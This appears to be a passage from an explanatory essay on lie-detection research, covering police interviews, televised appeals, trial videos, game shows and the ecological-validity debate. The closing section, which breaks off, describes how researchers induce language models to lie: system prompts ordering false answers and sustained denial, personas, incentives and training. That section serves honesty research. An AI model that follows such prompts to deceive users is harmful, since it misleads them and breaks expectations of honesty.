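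Equal detectability could mean that neither stakes nor self-selection matters, or that their effects cancel. If neither matters, laboratory results should carry over to low-stakes unsanctioned lies, such as a false excuse to a friend. If the effects cancel, such lies should be harder to detect than laboratory lies, because the liars are self-selected but have little to fear.

Studies that compare sanctioned and unsanctioned lies about the same event could separate the two, and a few exist. Neither Feeley's 1996 interviews nor Feeley and deTurck's 1998 anagram experiment is among the 144 samples, and Dunbar and colleagues published their study a year too late to be included. Pooling these studies would be difficult because some cues in Feeley and deTurck's experiment were stronger in sanctioned lies and others in unsanctioned ones. An average across cues could therefore be near zero even if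 permission changed every cue. A useful meta-analysis would have to report each cue separately and count the confessions in each condition.

Even coding motivation involves some judgment. A second rater checked a random 20 of the 125 documents and agreed with Bond's motivation codes in 90% of cases, the lowest agreement for any variable. Only 16 samples were coded at the top level, so moving one or two to another level would noticeably change the average.

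### Equal detectability through different cues

Hartwig and Bond's result concerns how well lies can be detected, not which cues reveal them. They say their analysis could not test Porter and ten Brinke's suggestion that high-stakes lies may differ in kind, with their own set of cues. In the 2003 meta-analysis, the eye-contact values change sign when senders have an incentive, which is a small example of the kind of difference Porter and ten Brinke suggested.

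The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use a laboratory formula on real cases. Consider two independent cues, pitch and lack of detail, with these invented strengths:

| Setting | d for pitch | d for lack of detail | Combined d | Accuracy of a formula fitted to that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in an experiment | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 68% |
| Suspects in an interview | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 68% |

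A meta-analyst would find lies equally detectable in the two settings. But the best formula for students gives lack of detail four and a half times as much weight as pitch. When an investigator applies it to the suspects, it separates lies from truths by a d of only 0.62, and accuracy drops to 62%, even with the cutoff adjusted for suspects. If stress raises everyone's pitch and the cutoff stays the same, the formula will also flag too many honest people.

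Hartwig and Bond's corrected correlation of 0.42 estimates how well a formula would predict deception in new statements of the same kind, from the same population and setting, so it does not show whether a formula developed on students would work on suspects. To find out, a researcher would have to fit the formula to laboratory lies, then test it, without changing the weights, on statements from real cases that are known to be true or false.

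## Lies told in police interviews, public appeals, courts and game shows

Researchers who study lies outside the laboratory use recordings of people who lied, often with their liberty or a large sum of money at stake. Because nobody assigned these people to lie, the researchers have to work out afterwards which statements were false and find true statements to compare them with. How they do this affects which cues to deception they can find.

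### Suspects who mixed lies with truths

In 2002, Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull published a study of 16 suspects whom police had interviewed on video about serious crimes such as murder, rape and arson. They compared each suspect's lies with true statements by the same person, so a habit such as fidgeting would appear in both. Of the 65 clips, 38 contained lies.

Vrij writes in *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve* that the team used only clips where reliable witnesses or forensic evidence showed whether the suspect was lying. According to Science News' *Deception Detection*, the police also relied on suspects' eventual confessions, and the researchers coded the videos before learning the police's conclusions. A coder who knows that a suspect is lying might be quicker to count a glance at the floor as a sign of lying.

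The team coded eight kinds of behaviour. When the suspects lied, their blinking fell from about 23.6 to 18.5 blinks a minute, and 13 of the 16 paused for longer. The men also moved their hands and arms less. But nine suspects looked away more when lying and seven looked away less, and fidgeting did not change consistently.

Vrij attributes this pattern to mental effort, because nervousness makes people blink more and concentration makes them blink less. He suggests that many suspects in serious cases are used to police interviews and so are less nervous than an outsider might expect. Suspects are also less intelligent than average, so they may find it harder to invent a convincing story.

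These results count against the idea that suspects become visibly more nervous whenever they lie. They are weaker evidence about whether guilty suspects are more nervous than innocent ones, because a man who fears a murder conviction probably stays afraid when he gives a true answer between two lies. Comparing his lies with his truths can reveal the extra effort of lying, but not fear that lasts for the whole interview.

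The number of behaviours tested also matters. If lying had no effect, a split of at least 13 to 3 in either direction would occur about 2% of the time for any one behaviour, and about 16% of the time for at least one of eight independent behaviours. The result for pauses is therefore fairly weak by itself.

The drop in blinking has more support from laboratory research. *Detecting deception via eyeblink frequency modulation* cites many studies in which mental effort reduced blinking, and an experiment suggesting that liars may make up for the drop with a flurry of blinks after the lie. If a clip continues for several seconds after the lie, the flurry could therefore hide the earlier drop.

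### When the truth is dangerous too

Davis, Markus and colleagues (2005), in *Behavioral Cues to Deception vs. Topic Incriminating Potential in Criminal Confessions*, questioned whether the truths in the 2002 study could fairly be compared with the lies. In one published example a suspect told the truth about the victim's alcohol problem, and in another a suspect lied about when he entered the crime scene. A suspect might pause before answering the second question because the answer could incriminate him, even if he then told the truth.

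Davis and colleagues studied 28 suspects who gave videotaped statements to New York prosecutors after the police had interrogated them. Courts convicted 19 of them of murder. Most had admitted some involvement but played down their part, for example by claiming self-defence.

For 21 of the interviews, a detective from the case went through the transcript line by line with a psychologist. For the other seven, an experienced detective checked the transcript against the criminal records. About 20% of the confirmations came from laboratory evidence, 40% from crime scene analysis and 40% from witnesses or suspects. The researchers called an utterance true only if they could confirm every detail, and false if they could disprove at least one. This gave them 229 true utterances and 108 false ones, which lasted about five seconds on average.

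Students who did not know which utterances were false then rated how incriminating each topic was, from 1 (such as a nickname) to 4 (such as who had the weapon). The two least incriminating categories contained 16% of the lies and 40% of the truths. In a simple comparison of lies and truths, any behaviour provoked by incriminating questions would therefore look like a cue to lying.

To address this, the researchers adjusted for topic, speaker and type of evidence. The behaviours in this table still distinguished lies from truths, although the results for exaggerated expressions and "um" were borderline.

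| Behaviour | Utterances containing it | Share that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "I don't know" to an answer | 18 | 89% |
| Repeating words or phrases three or more times | 12 | 83% |
| Shaking the head for a long time | 18 | 78% |
| Exaggerated expression or gesture | 22 | 73% |
| Burst of stammering or broken-off phrases | 21 | 71% |
| "Um", "uh", sighs and similar sounds | 73 | 23% |
| All utterances | 337 | 32% |

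Davis and colleagues thought some of these behaviours looked like protesting too much. Faster speech, more gesturing and livelier movement accompanied dangerous topics but did not help to distinguish lies from truths.

In most mock crimes, only the liars have anything to fear, so behaviour caused by stress can look like a cue to deception. Davis and colleagues had a better comparison because many of the true statements came from guilty people describing acts for which they could go to prison.

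In Davis and colleagues' data, a rule that called an utterance a lie if it contained any of the first five behaviours in the table was right 78% of the time. But 68% of the utterances were true, so calling every utterance true would have been right 68% of the time. The rule caught 48% of lies and wrongly flagged 7% of truths, so it would be right about 70% of the time if half the utterances were lies. Even that figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the five behaviours after seeing which ones worked on these utterances.

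The reported AUC of 0.895 comes from a model that took into account who was speaking, how dangerous the topic was and what kind of evidence had established the truth, as well as the behaviours. Those three facts alone accounted for more of the model's fit than the behaviours added. A detective with a new suspect would not know how often that suspect lies, so the AUC can't show how well the behaviours would reveal lies in a new case.

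### How solved cases shape the sample

Senior prosecutors chose which tapes Davis and colleagues could study, picking cases with a great deal of evidence. All the suspects were found guilty. The researchers could not include suspects who had proved their innocence, because those records were sealed. The study therefore can't show how often innocent people's denials contain the same behaviours.

The way researchers check statements also affects which ones they can use. In the 21 interviews that detectives reviewed in person, 36% of the utterances about the victim, the scene and similar details were false. In the seven that a detective checked against written records, the figure was 67%. Davis and colleagues suspect that the records seldom contained enough to confirm true statements of this kind. A file may show that a suspect lied about where a bystander stood, but it won't confirm every harmless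 detail.

Researchers can also confuse lying with guilt. In a thesis on homicide interviews, *Examining How Suspect Veracity and Culpability Effect Interviewer and Interviewee Behaviour*, Miller (2024) treats the two as separate variables because earlier work has often merged them. A guilty suspect may truthfully describe his journey home, and an innocent one may lie about the same evening to hide an affair. A researcher who labels whole interviews by the verdict would mislabel both statements.

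### Appeals for missing relatives

When someone disappears, relatives sometimes appeal on television for help, and some of them turn out to have killed the missing person. In *Cry Me a River*, ten Brinke and Porter (2012) studied appeals by 78 people from several countries, about half of whom were later convicted of the killing. They went through the footage frame by frame, coding speech, body language and facial expressions.

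The deceptive speakers often failed to produce convincing sadness, and some showed traces of happiness. They also used fewer words and more tentative language. According to UBC Okanagan's *Emotional pleas focus of extensive psychology study* (2011), ten Brinke thought that phrases such as "if you are out there" implied that the missing person might be dead. She warned that the researchers could not simply tell the police that someone was lying.

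Wright Whelan and colleagues (2014), in *High-stakes lies*, found more equivocal language, looking away, head shaking and speech errors in deceptive appeals than in honest ones. Honest speakers talked more about their hope of finding the person alive, their affection for the person and their own pain, and they avoided brutal language.

The stakes in these appeals are extremely high, and the liars chose to lie without a researcher's involvement. But the liars and the truth-tellers are different people in very different situations. A killer who begs for his wife's return is lying about what he knows, hiding what he did and pretending to grieve, while an honest husband does none of these things. If the killer looks less sad, researchers can't tell whether this is because he is lying or because he is not sad.

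Like the student nurses' smiles, the facial findings fit Ekman and Friesen's original idea of leakage better than the later claim about fear of being caught. The facial findings may have little bearing on a suspect who denies a burglary, because he doesn't have to fake grief.

*Subjective Cues to Deception in a High Stakes Situation* examined how observers perceive people making such appeals and concluded that some cues may appear only when the stakes are real and high. But it also argued that some apparent cues may come from how observers see offenders as people rather than from lying. For example, if killers seem cold to observers in ordinary conversation, they will also seem cold in an honest appeal.

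Selection could exaggerate the differences further. An unconvincing appeal may lead detectives to suspect the speaker and search their house. A killer who appeals convincingly may never face trial, and researchers would then leave him out or count him as honest. The deceptive sample would therefore contain too many unconvincing liars. In well-known cases, coders may also recognise the speaker and remember the verdict.

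### Testimony in court

In 2015, Verónica Pérez-Rosas and her colleagues published a collection of trial videos that many computer scientists have since used to train lie detectors. It contains 121 clips, 61 deceptive and 60 truthful, from 56 people. The clips average about 28 seconds. The researchers' own system, which combined words with facial expressions and gestures, classified between 60% and 75% of the clips correctly.

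The researchers labeled the clips using verdicts, exonerations and police investigations. They could label a defendant's denial as deceptive if a court found him guilty, and they treated statements by exonerated prisoners as true. But every exonerated prisoner had first been found guilty, which shows that verdicts are sometimes wrong.

The researchers also labelled witnesses' testimony as deceptive if it supported a guilty defendant, so an honest mistake could count as a lie. A detector trained on these labels may partly detect which side a witness is on.

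The 121 clips come from 56 people, so many speakers appear more than once. If a researcher trains a classifier on two deceptive clips of a defendant and tests it on a third, the classifier can succeed by recognising his face, voice or courtroom. A fair test uses people, and preferably trials, that do not appear in the training data.

### Promises on television

In some game shows, the outcome reveals whether a contestant kept their word. The British programme *Golden Balls* ended with two contestants secretly choosing whether to split or steal a jackpot, often worth thousands of pounds. If both chose to split, they shared it. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. The contestants talked before choosing, and each usually tried to persuade the other that they would split.

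In the 2019 paper *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder sorted contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'll split if you do" adds a condition, and "I want us both to go home happy" only hints at a promise. Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to split. Turmunkh and colleagues suggest that people who plan to steal dislike telling an outright lie, so they choose words they can later defend as true.

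The show's rules allow contestants to mislead each other, and both players know this. Their statements therefore come close to high-stakes lies told with permission, the combination missing from Hartwig and Bond's meta-analysis, although the permission came from a broadcaster rather than a researcher. If contestants do avoid outright lies, they may still feel some discomfort about lying despite having permission, or they may just want to avoid looking bad on national television.

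This tendency to mislead without saying anything false would be hard to see in a mock crime, because the researcher usually tells participants which false story to give instead of letting them choose their own words. It would also be hard to see in Davis and colleagues' data, because they selected only clear assertions and denials.

The label isn't perfect. A contestant might mean her promise to split and then change her mind a minute later, so her choice proves that she broke the promise but not that she was lying when she made it.

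Television has also produced unsanctioned lies about much larger sums. Vrij describes the case of Charles Ingram, whom a British court found guilty of cheating to win £1,000,000 on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* Staff became suspicious partly because he and his wife seemed less jubilant than new millionaires should. Vrij suggests that the couple may have been less happy because they feared being caught and knew the win was not legitimate. But nobody knows how many honest winners also looked subdued, because there was no reason to investigate them.

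### Judging high-stakes lies

For *Detecting true lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) showed 99 police officers clips of police suspects. Vrij reports that the officers judged 54 lies and truths and were right 65% of the time, well above the usual 54% in laboratory studies. In a 2006 follow-up listed in the British magazine *The Psychologist*, officers who took four such tests averaged 72% accuracy.

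The officers may have done well because the stakes were higher, or because they knew what a plausible account of a crime sounds like. Mann and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Officers who said they relied on the suspect's story tended to be more accurate, while those who mentioned looking away or fidgeting as cues tended to be less accurate. Officers with more experience of interviewing suspects also tended to be more accurate. To separate the effect of this knowledge from that of stakes, researchers would need to show the same officers low-stakes lies about similar events.

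Knowing the facts can help even more. In one murder case that Vrij describes, a suspect gave a detailed account of visiting a village market on the afternoon in question. The detectives knew that the market had been cancelled that day, so they caught the lie without needing any cue from his behaviour.

Accuracy is much lower for appeals about missing relatives. In *Video killed the radio star*, 231 people judged appeals by honest relatives and deceptive killers. They were right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, despite the extreme stakes for the speakers. They watched the video with or without sound, listened to the sound alone or read a transcript. They had no interview to follow and probably knew little about the cases.

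### Why a few speakers can mislead

Any of these results could also depend on which speakers the researchers used. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) tested how much this matters with data from 50 students who had judged one another's answers. Each student answered eight short questions on topics such as a favourite holiday destination, and lied in about half of the answers. The students made more than 19,000 judgments in total.

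The researchers then simulated smaller experiments. They drew a random set of judges and senders from the data, took one judgment from each pair and calculated the average accuracy. They repeated this 20,000 times for each combination of number of judges and number of senders. All the experiments in this table have 1,000 judgments and an average accuracy of about 55%.

| Senders | Judges | Standard deviation of the result |
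|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 points |
| 2 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.8 points |

With one sender and 1,000 judges, about one experiment in twenty would give accuracy below 43% or above 67%. Adding more judges would hardly help, because they would all be judging the same person. Senders vary more than judges because some liars look honest to almost everyone, and some honest people look like liars. Levine and colleagues recommend at least 20 senders with 50 judges to keep a result within ten points of the average.

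The choice of suspects alone can't easily explain the police officers' 65% accuracy. With ten senders and 100 judges, 65% would be about four standard deviations above the average in the simulations. But suspects in murder and arson cases may vary much more than students talking about holidays, so the simulations probably understate the uncertainty.

How honest a speaker looks distorts accuracy more when each speaker only lies or only tells the truth, as in the appeals. In Levine and colleagues' data, each student did both, so one who always looked honest would fool judges when lying but be believed when telling the truth, and the errors partly cancelled. A killer who looks honest in his only appeal also fools judges, but he has no truthful appeal to offset the error.

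In an extreme, invented case, half of all people look honest to everyone and the other half look dishonest, whether or not they are lying. If a researcher shows 1,000 observers appeals by two liars and two truth-tellers, there is a one in sixteen chance that both liars will look dishonest and both truth-tellers honest. All 1,000 observers will then judge every appeal correctly, although they have no ability to detect lies.

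Levine and colleagues simulated judgments, but a similar limit applies to cues that researchers code. Suppose lying makes some suspects blink more and others blink less, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. In samples of 16 suspects, the average change will typically differ from zero by about a quarter of a unit. Coding a hundred clips per suspect would measure each person's change more precisely but would not make the 16 suspects more representative.

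### Which laboratory cues recur

The field studies repeat some laboratory findings and contradict others. They also disagree with each other.

| Cue | Laboratory lies | Field lies |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking | Decreases during the lie, may rise afterwards | Decreased in police suspects |
| Pauses | Increased in deTurck's cheaters | Longer in the 2002 suspects; no difference in Davis and colleagues |
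| Hand and arm movements | Usually decrease, though deTurck's cheaters gestured more | Decreased in the men in 2002; no difference in Davis and colleagues |
| Looking away | Slightly more, but only with an incentive | No consistent change in suspects; more in deceptive appeals |
| Fidgeting | Increased in Li and colleagues, but not a reliable cue overall | No consistent change in suspects |
| "Um" and "uh" | More in lies in a 2020 experiment | Slightly more in truths in Davis and colleagues |
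| Repeated words | More in lies | More in lies in Davis and colleagues |
| Length | Often shorter | Shorter in appeals; no difference in Davis and colleagues |
| Long head shaking | Not among the main cues | More in lies in Davis and colleagues; Wright Whelan and colleagues also found more head shaking |

Reduced blinking and repeated words are the clearest matches, though each rests on one field study in the table. The results for looking away may differ because Mann, Vrij and Bull compared each suspect's lies with the same suspect's truthful statements, while Wright Whelan and colleagues compared killers with innocent relatives. If a killer avoids the camera whenever he talks about his victim, that would show up only in the second comparison.

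The findings on pauses may conflict because the studies covered different kinds of interview. Davis and colleagues studied partial confessions, in which suspects paused before serious admissions as often as before lies. Many of the suspects in the 2002 study denied any involvement, so they may have had fewer painful truths to tell.

"Um" is the clearest reversal, but the evidence for it is weak. In Davis and colleagues' data, 77% of utterances containing "um" or similar sounds were true, compared with 68% of all utterances. They suggest that people might make these sounds while trying to remember something or phrase it more gently, whereas repeating words gives a liar time to invent an answer. A study that counts both as "speech disturbances" could find no difference between lies and truths because the two effects cancel out.

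Some cues have no laboratory equivalent because they depend on what the lie is about. A student who denies taking a wallet has no reason to express hope that a relative is alive. Researchers could look for this cue in a staged appeal, but they could not recreate the grief of the honest speakers.

The police studies by Mann, Vrij and Bull and by Davis and colleagues also didn't code vocal pitch, and higher pitch was the cue that incentives strengthened most in the 2003 meta-analysis. These studies therefore can't show whether real suspects' voices rise in pitch when they lie, which is one of leakage theory's clearest predictions about high stakes.

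## The debate over ecological validity

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experiments on sanctioned lies can show how suspects behave. Critics want researchers to study lies that matter to the liar. Defenders answer that lies are about as detectable in experiments as in criminal cases. Tim Levine, whose laboratory ran the trivia game, thinks the bigger problem is the task that experiments give liars and judges.

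### The critics' argument

In their 1993 book *Deceptive Communication*, Gerald Miller and James Stiff suggested that the stakes in typical experiments are too low to produce noticeable cues, according to a second paper by Wright Whelan and colleagues that is also titled *High-stakes lies*. Later critics extended the idea into an argument with four steps:

1. Liars show cues when they care about the lie and fear what will happen if it fails.
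2. Students who lie for a researcher have little reason to care or to be afraid.
3. Recordings of these students therefore contain few cues, and even a skilled judge would do little better than chance with them.
4. The usual accuracy of about 54% therefore says little about how well a detective can judge a suspect.

In 2003, Frank and Feeley applied this reasoning to police training. A course might teach officers to recognise real signs of lying and still look useless if researchers tested them on lies without those signs.

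In *Police Lie Detection Accuracy*, O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues (2009) compared 23 studies in which 31 groups of police from eight countries judged lies and truths. Officers who judged high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than those who judged low-stakes ones. Hartwig and Bond report that O'Sullivan and colleagues therefore called the claim that accuracy is near chance a "mistaken conclusion".

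Five of the 23 studies used recordings of real suspects, and officers' average accuracy in those five ranged from 64% to 72%. But Mann, Vrij and their colleagues ran all five, and the study with the lowest figure used recordings of a single convicted murderer. Restrictions also prevented the researchers from playing the recordings to people outside the police, so the five studies can't show whether the officers did well because of the stakes or because they were police officers.

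The other difficulty is what counts as high stakes. Humintell's *Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (2010), a summary by a company that sells training in reading emotions, quotes the definition that O'Sullivan and colleagues used, which includes lies about a strongly held opinion or an emotion the liar is feeling, as well as lies about a serious crime. Frank and Ekman's opinion lies and the student nurses' lies about gruesome films would both qualify, even though researchers had asked for them.

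Hartwig and Bond's highly motivated samples, by contrast, contained only unsanctioned lies from outside the laboratory. Both results could be correct, since the two teams sorted lies differently and measured different things. O'Sullivan and colleagues compared officers' accuracy, while Hartwig and Bond compared how well a formula could separate lies from truths.

Two more critical commentaries appeared in 2012, replying to an article in which Vrij and Pär Anders Granhag argued that cues to deception depend on the questions an interviewer asks. Frank and Svetieva titled theirs *Lies Worth Catching Involve Both Emotion and Cognition*. Buckley (2012), in *Detection of deception researchers need to collaborate with experienced practitioners*, agreed with Vrij and Granhag that research should better reflect the situations in which practitioners work. According to Hartwig and Bond, he also claimed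 that lies become easier to detect as studies come closer to real conditions.

### Who teaches lie detection

Joseph Buckley is president of John E. Reid and Associates, a Chicago firm that teaches interrogation. According to Temple Law Review's *Joseph P. Buckley III*, he has been with the firm since 1971, co-wrote *Criminal Interrogation and Confessions* and lectures to law enforcement. The firm's Reid Technique is an accusatory style of interrogation, and training in it includes judging from a suspect's behaviour whether he is lying. If laboratory findings that cues to lying are faint and that people judge them poorly also apply to suspects, they cast doubt on that part of the training.

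Buckley and Humintell both have a commercial interest in the dispute. Hartwig and Bond suspect that practitioners resist the laboratory findings partly because their work depends on judging credibility. But researchers who have spent their careers on mock crimes also have something to lose if the critics are right. These interests don't determine whether either side's arguments are sound.

Buyers are unusually receptive to training in nonverbal lie detection. Levine (2018) points out that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, so a trainer who teaches this tells customers what they already believe. A course can therefore seem convincing even if no one has tested whether it works.

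The Reid approach has a history of field research. Reid and his colleague Arther published observations of real suspects in 1953, but their study, like much field research, had weak ground truth.

### Equal detectability and different cues

Hartwig and Bond's meta-analysis is the defenders' main evidence. It contradicts Buckley's claim because the formulas did about equally well on highly motivated and unmotivated lies. It also undermines the third step in the critics' argument. The formulas distinguished even unmotivated lies from truths at rates well above chance, so the recordings contained cues that human judges missed or misused.

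Hartwig and Bond add that laboratory and field results usually agree in other parts of psychology. They cite a 1999 review by Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, which found substantial agreement across topics such as aggression, helping, memory and depression. This support is only indirect, because deception could be an exception.

Philosophers have also defended the laboratory experiments. Some theories of when we should trust what people tell us assume that listeners can notice signs of insincerity. Elizabeth Fricker, who holds such a theory, has asked whether the experiments that count against this assumption apply to real life. The philosophy chapter *Deception detection research* argues that they do. It draws partly on research into how often people lie and what they lie about, so the relevant comparison is with ordinary conversation.

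The critics had another argument about forensic cases, which Hartwig and Bond did not test. In *The truth about lies*, Porter and ten Brinke (2010) suggested that high-stakes lies might have their own cues, and they thought that some signs of lying vary greatly from person to person. An average across many liars would miss a sign that only one of them shows, even if it is reliable for that person.

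The forensic chapter *Evaluating Truthfulness* (2009) makes a similar point with a criminal who lies about the same misdeed twice, first to friends in a bar and then in court. According to the chapter, he might use the same words both times but would feel very different, and his motivation should affect which signs of lying appear and how strong they are.

If cues change with the setting, a list of cues from murder interviews might fail in fraud interviews, and trainers would have to test it again in each kind of case.

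### Levine's objection to the task

Levine took a third position in another 2018 article. He argued that the "ecology" of the deception laboratory, meaning the conditions under which people lie and others judge them, differs from ordinary life in several ways that have little to do with stakes.

| In a typical experiment | Outside the laboratory |
|---|---|
| A researcher assigns people to lie | People decide for themselves, usually because a lie would solve a problem |
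| Liars must say something false | They can also mislead by leaving things out or being vague |
| A researcher asks judges whether each statement is a lie | Listeners often have no reason to think about lying |
| Half the statements are lies | The share varies and is rarely half |
| Judges must decide at once | Listeners can often wait and change their minds |
| Judges have only the statement | Listeners can check facts, ask others or persuade the liar to confess |

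Raising the reward for a successful lie changes none of these conditions. A researcher could put a month's wages at stake and still have judges watch a one-minute clip with no way to check what they hear.

The share of statements that are lies can change a judge's accuracy even if the judge and the kind of lie stay the same. Suppose a fairly trusting judge correctly identifies 65% of truths and 43% of lies. If half the statements are lies, the judge's accuracy is 54%. If only one in ten is a lie, accuracy rises to about 63%, because the judge's trust is usually justified. If nine in ten are lies, it falls to about 45%.

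High accuracy can therefore be less impressive than it looks. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which an interrogator trained in the Reid Technique questioned 33 students after a quiz, four of whom had cheated. The researchers expected him to do well because he could ask strategic questions. An interviewer who believed every student would have been right 88% of the time without catching any of the cheats. Researchers need to report accuracy separately for liars and honest people whenever the groups differ much in size.

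Levine considered several settings, including everyday conversation, criminal investigations, high-stakes lies in the media and security screening. An experiment can resemble different settings in different ways. Airport screeners, for example, must look for deception and decide quickly, as laboratory judges do, but very few of the passengers they see are likely to be hiding something serious. Viewers of a televised appeal watch passively, as laboratory judges do, but most are not asked for a verdict.

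In *'Language of lies'* (Nahari, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2019), a collection of short commentaries by researchers and practitioners, Granhag makes a related complaint about experiments, which normally end with a verdict of "truth" or "lie". A detective's opinion that a suspect lied has no value as evidence in court, so the detective has to use it to decide what to ask or check next. An only moderately accurate method might help if it points the detective towards a claim that can be checked, but a study that stops at the verdict can't show this.

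### Brunswik's representative design

Levine's objection resembles one that the psychologist Egon Brunswik raised in the mid-twentieth century. Brunswik thought psychologists carefully sampled people but neglected to sample the situations in which they studied them. He proposed representative design, which draws situations from the environment to which the results should apply. To study how well people judge size, for instance, he had a student go about her daily life, interrupted her at irregular moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

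Deception researchers now mostly use "ecological validity" to mean how realistic a study is, which is closer to what Brunswik meant by "representative design". Brunswik used "ecological validity" more narrowly, for how closely a cue is related in the natural environment to the thing it indicates. Reduced blinking, for example, would have high ecological validity in police interviews if it usually accompanied lies there. A realistic study might find that a popular cue has no ecological validity in Brunswik's sense because it is unrelated to lying.

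A representative study of police interviews would take a random sample of interviews, keep whatever share of lies they contained, and give judges the evidence the detectives had. Researchers can't fully do this because they know the truth only in solved cases.

Representative design also gives up some of the control that random assignment provides. Guilty suspects may face stronger evidence and harder questions than innocent ones. If a researcher leaves these differences in place, the results can show what predicts lying in police interviews, but not which behaviours lying itself causes. That may be enough for an officer deciding whom to investigate further, but it isn't enough for a psychologist testing leakage theory.

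### What counts as detecting a lie in police work

King and Dunn started a related exchange about police work. In *Detecting deception in field settings* (2010), they compared the signs of lying listed in 18 criminal justice textbooks with the psychological research and found that much of what the textbooks claimed was wrong. They also concluded that criminal justice practitioners in controlled studies rarely do better than chance or than people outside the profession, and that detecting lies in the field is extremely difficult without technology or complicated aids.

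Blair, Levine and colleagues (2012) reviewed the literature in *The gap between reality and research* and concluded instead that people can detect lies at rates significantly above chance in police settings if they take an "ecological approach". They recommended that officers examine coherence and correspondence rather than demeanour (how a person looks and sounds). An account is coherent if it does not contradict itself, and it has correspondence if it fits what is known from other sources. The detectives who knew that the village market had been cancelled used correspondence.

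Both reviews advise officers not to rely on the demeanour cues in police manuals, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. King and Dunn emphasise how badly people do when they look for signs of lying. Blair, Levine and colleagues also count checking a story against the facts as lie detection, and many experiments make such checking impossible.

Catching lies by checking facts still takes skill, because the detective must choose which claim to check and ask a question that produces a checkable answer. Officers don't always have facts to check against, which seriously limits this approach. An innocent suspect can also misremember a date, so a mismatch may be a mistake rather than a lie.

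People's memories of lies they have uncovered support the wider definition. Sanchez describes a meta-analysis of four studies by Masip and Sanchez, in which 82% of the indicators people reported were non-behavioural, such as evidence or information from someone else, and 17% were behavioural. A later study did not find this pattern. The method also misses every lie that succeeded, so it can show how people uncovered lies but not what share of all lies they detect.

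### How detectable lies are

The defenders have the better evidence on this question. Hartwig and Bond's result makes a large effect of stakes unlikely, unless self-selection hid it.

Hartwig and Bond compared interviews with monologues and conversations, but they acknowledge that they had too few samples to compare different kinds of interview. This limitation matters more for Levine's position than for the critics'. Other research suggests that strategic questions can make cues stronger, so lies may be much easier to detect in good interviews than in bad ones, which an average would not show.

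### Which cues mark lies

Critics of laboratory studies have the better argument, although their evidence is thin. In the 2003 meta-analysis, pitch and eye contact changed with incentives, and the field studies reproduced some laboratory cues but not others. These findings mean that nobody should assume a laboratory cue will work on suspects, though they don't show that high-stakes lies have a distinct set of cues.

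Even two laboratory studies can require different cutoffs. In another commentary in *'Language of lies'*, Taylor, Maroño and Warmelink examined two interview methods based on counting the details a person gives, on the theory that truth-tellers give more. They used published means and standard deviations to simulate individual scores, then looked for a single cutoff that could separate liars from truth-tellers in every study. They found none, because any cutoff would either have classed all the truth-tellers in one study as liars or cleared all the liars in another.

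They also calculated how many liars each method would catch if the cutoff were strict enough to accuse no truth-tellers in that study. The average was about 40%, but it ranged from 0% to 88% across studies. An investigator would not know which of these studies most resembled the case at hand. This problem exists even when the stakes are low, and it supports Levine's doubt about using cues to decide whether a specific statement is a lie.

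### How well people judge lies

The critics can point to studies in which people detected high-stakes lies well. Wright Whelan and Wheatcroft (2017), in *Police officers' beliefs*, say that research has consistently found that police can detect such lies. In an earlier study by Wright Whelan and colleagues, 70 police officers and 37 students watched 36 appeals for missing or murdered relatives. Half of the people making the appeals were later convicted of involvement in the crime. After the researchers excluded cases that a participant recognised, the officers were right 72% of the time and the students 68%.

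In 33 of the 36 appeals, the majority of observers judged correctly. If each majority verdict had been a coin toss, a result this good would occur about once in nine million attempts. The honest and deceptive speakers therefore differed in some way that observers could see, but the difference may not have been the lying itself. Accuracy was no higher for longer appeals, and Wright Whelan and colleagues suggest that observers may have recognised a type of person rather than specific cues.

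Experience does not explain the results well either. Detectives who regularly interviewed suspects were no more accurate than firearms officers who didn't, and years of service made no difference. The police were more accurate than the students only on deceptive appeals. Wright Whelan and colleagues suggest that even limited police experience may make officers more inclined to suspect a lie.

In *Video killed the radio star*, however, observers of such appeals barely beat chance. The speakers in both studies faced extreme stakes, so something else must explain the difference. It may be the choice of appeals, or that Wright Whelan and colleagues gave their observers a short summary of each case before the appeal.

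High stakes alone therefore do not make people good at catching liars. Experiments, including the trivia-game interviews, provide stronger evidence that better questions improve detection. Sanchez also cites eight experiments by Blair and colleagues (2010) as evidence that observers detect lies better when they have information beyond the speaker's behaviour.

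## How researchers get language models to lie

Researchers who build honesty measures for AI need labelled examples of lies, just as psychologists do. They work with language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies then train these models further to answer as helpful, honest assistants. This training discourages deliberate falsehoods, so researchers have developed several ways to get models to lie.

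| Method | Who decides to deceive | What stands in for stakes | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Researcher | Nothing, or a reason given in the prompt | The instruction, or a comparison with the correct answer |
| Persona | Researcher, by choosing a character with false views | Staying in character | A comparison with the facts or with the model's usual answer |
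| Incentive without instruction | Model, in a scenario the researcher wrote | A reward or threat described in the prompt | A comparison with facts in the scenario |
| Training | Researcher, by choosing the training examples | Past training | The behaviour the researcher trained, ideally with a check on the model's beliefs |
| Deception that arises unasked | Model | Whatever the task and past training happen to favour | An investigation afterwards |

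A model "decides" here only in the sense that nothing in its prompt, the text it receives, settles whether the answer will be true.

### Instructions and personas

Directly instructing a model to lie is the closest equivalent of a mock crime. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, which sets up its task, before the user's messages. A researcher might write the system prompt "Answer every geography question wrongly, and never admit it", ask for the capital of Australia, and get the answer "Sydney".

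In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) combined trivia questions with 64 system prompts meant to produce lies and 64 meant to produce honest answers. Some of the prompts for lying were plain instructions, others used pressure or role-play, and half also told the model to keep up the lie if the user challenged it. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance.

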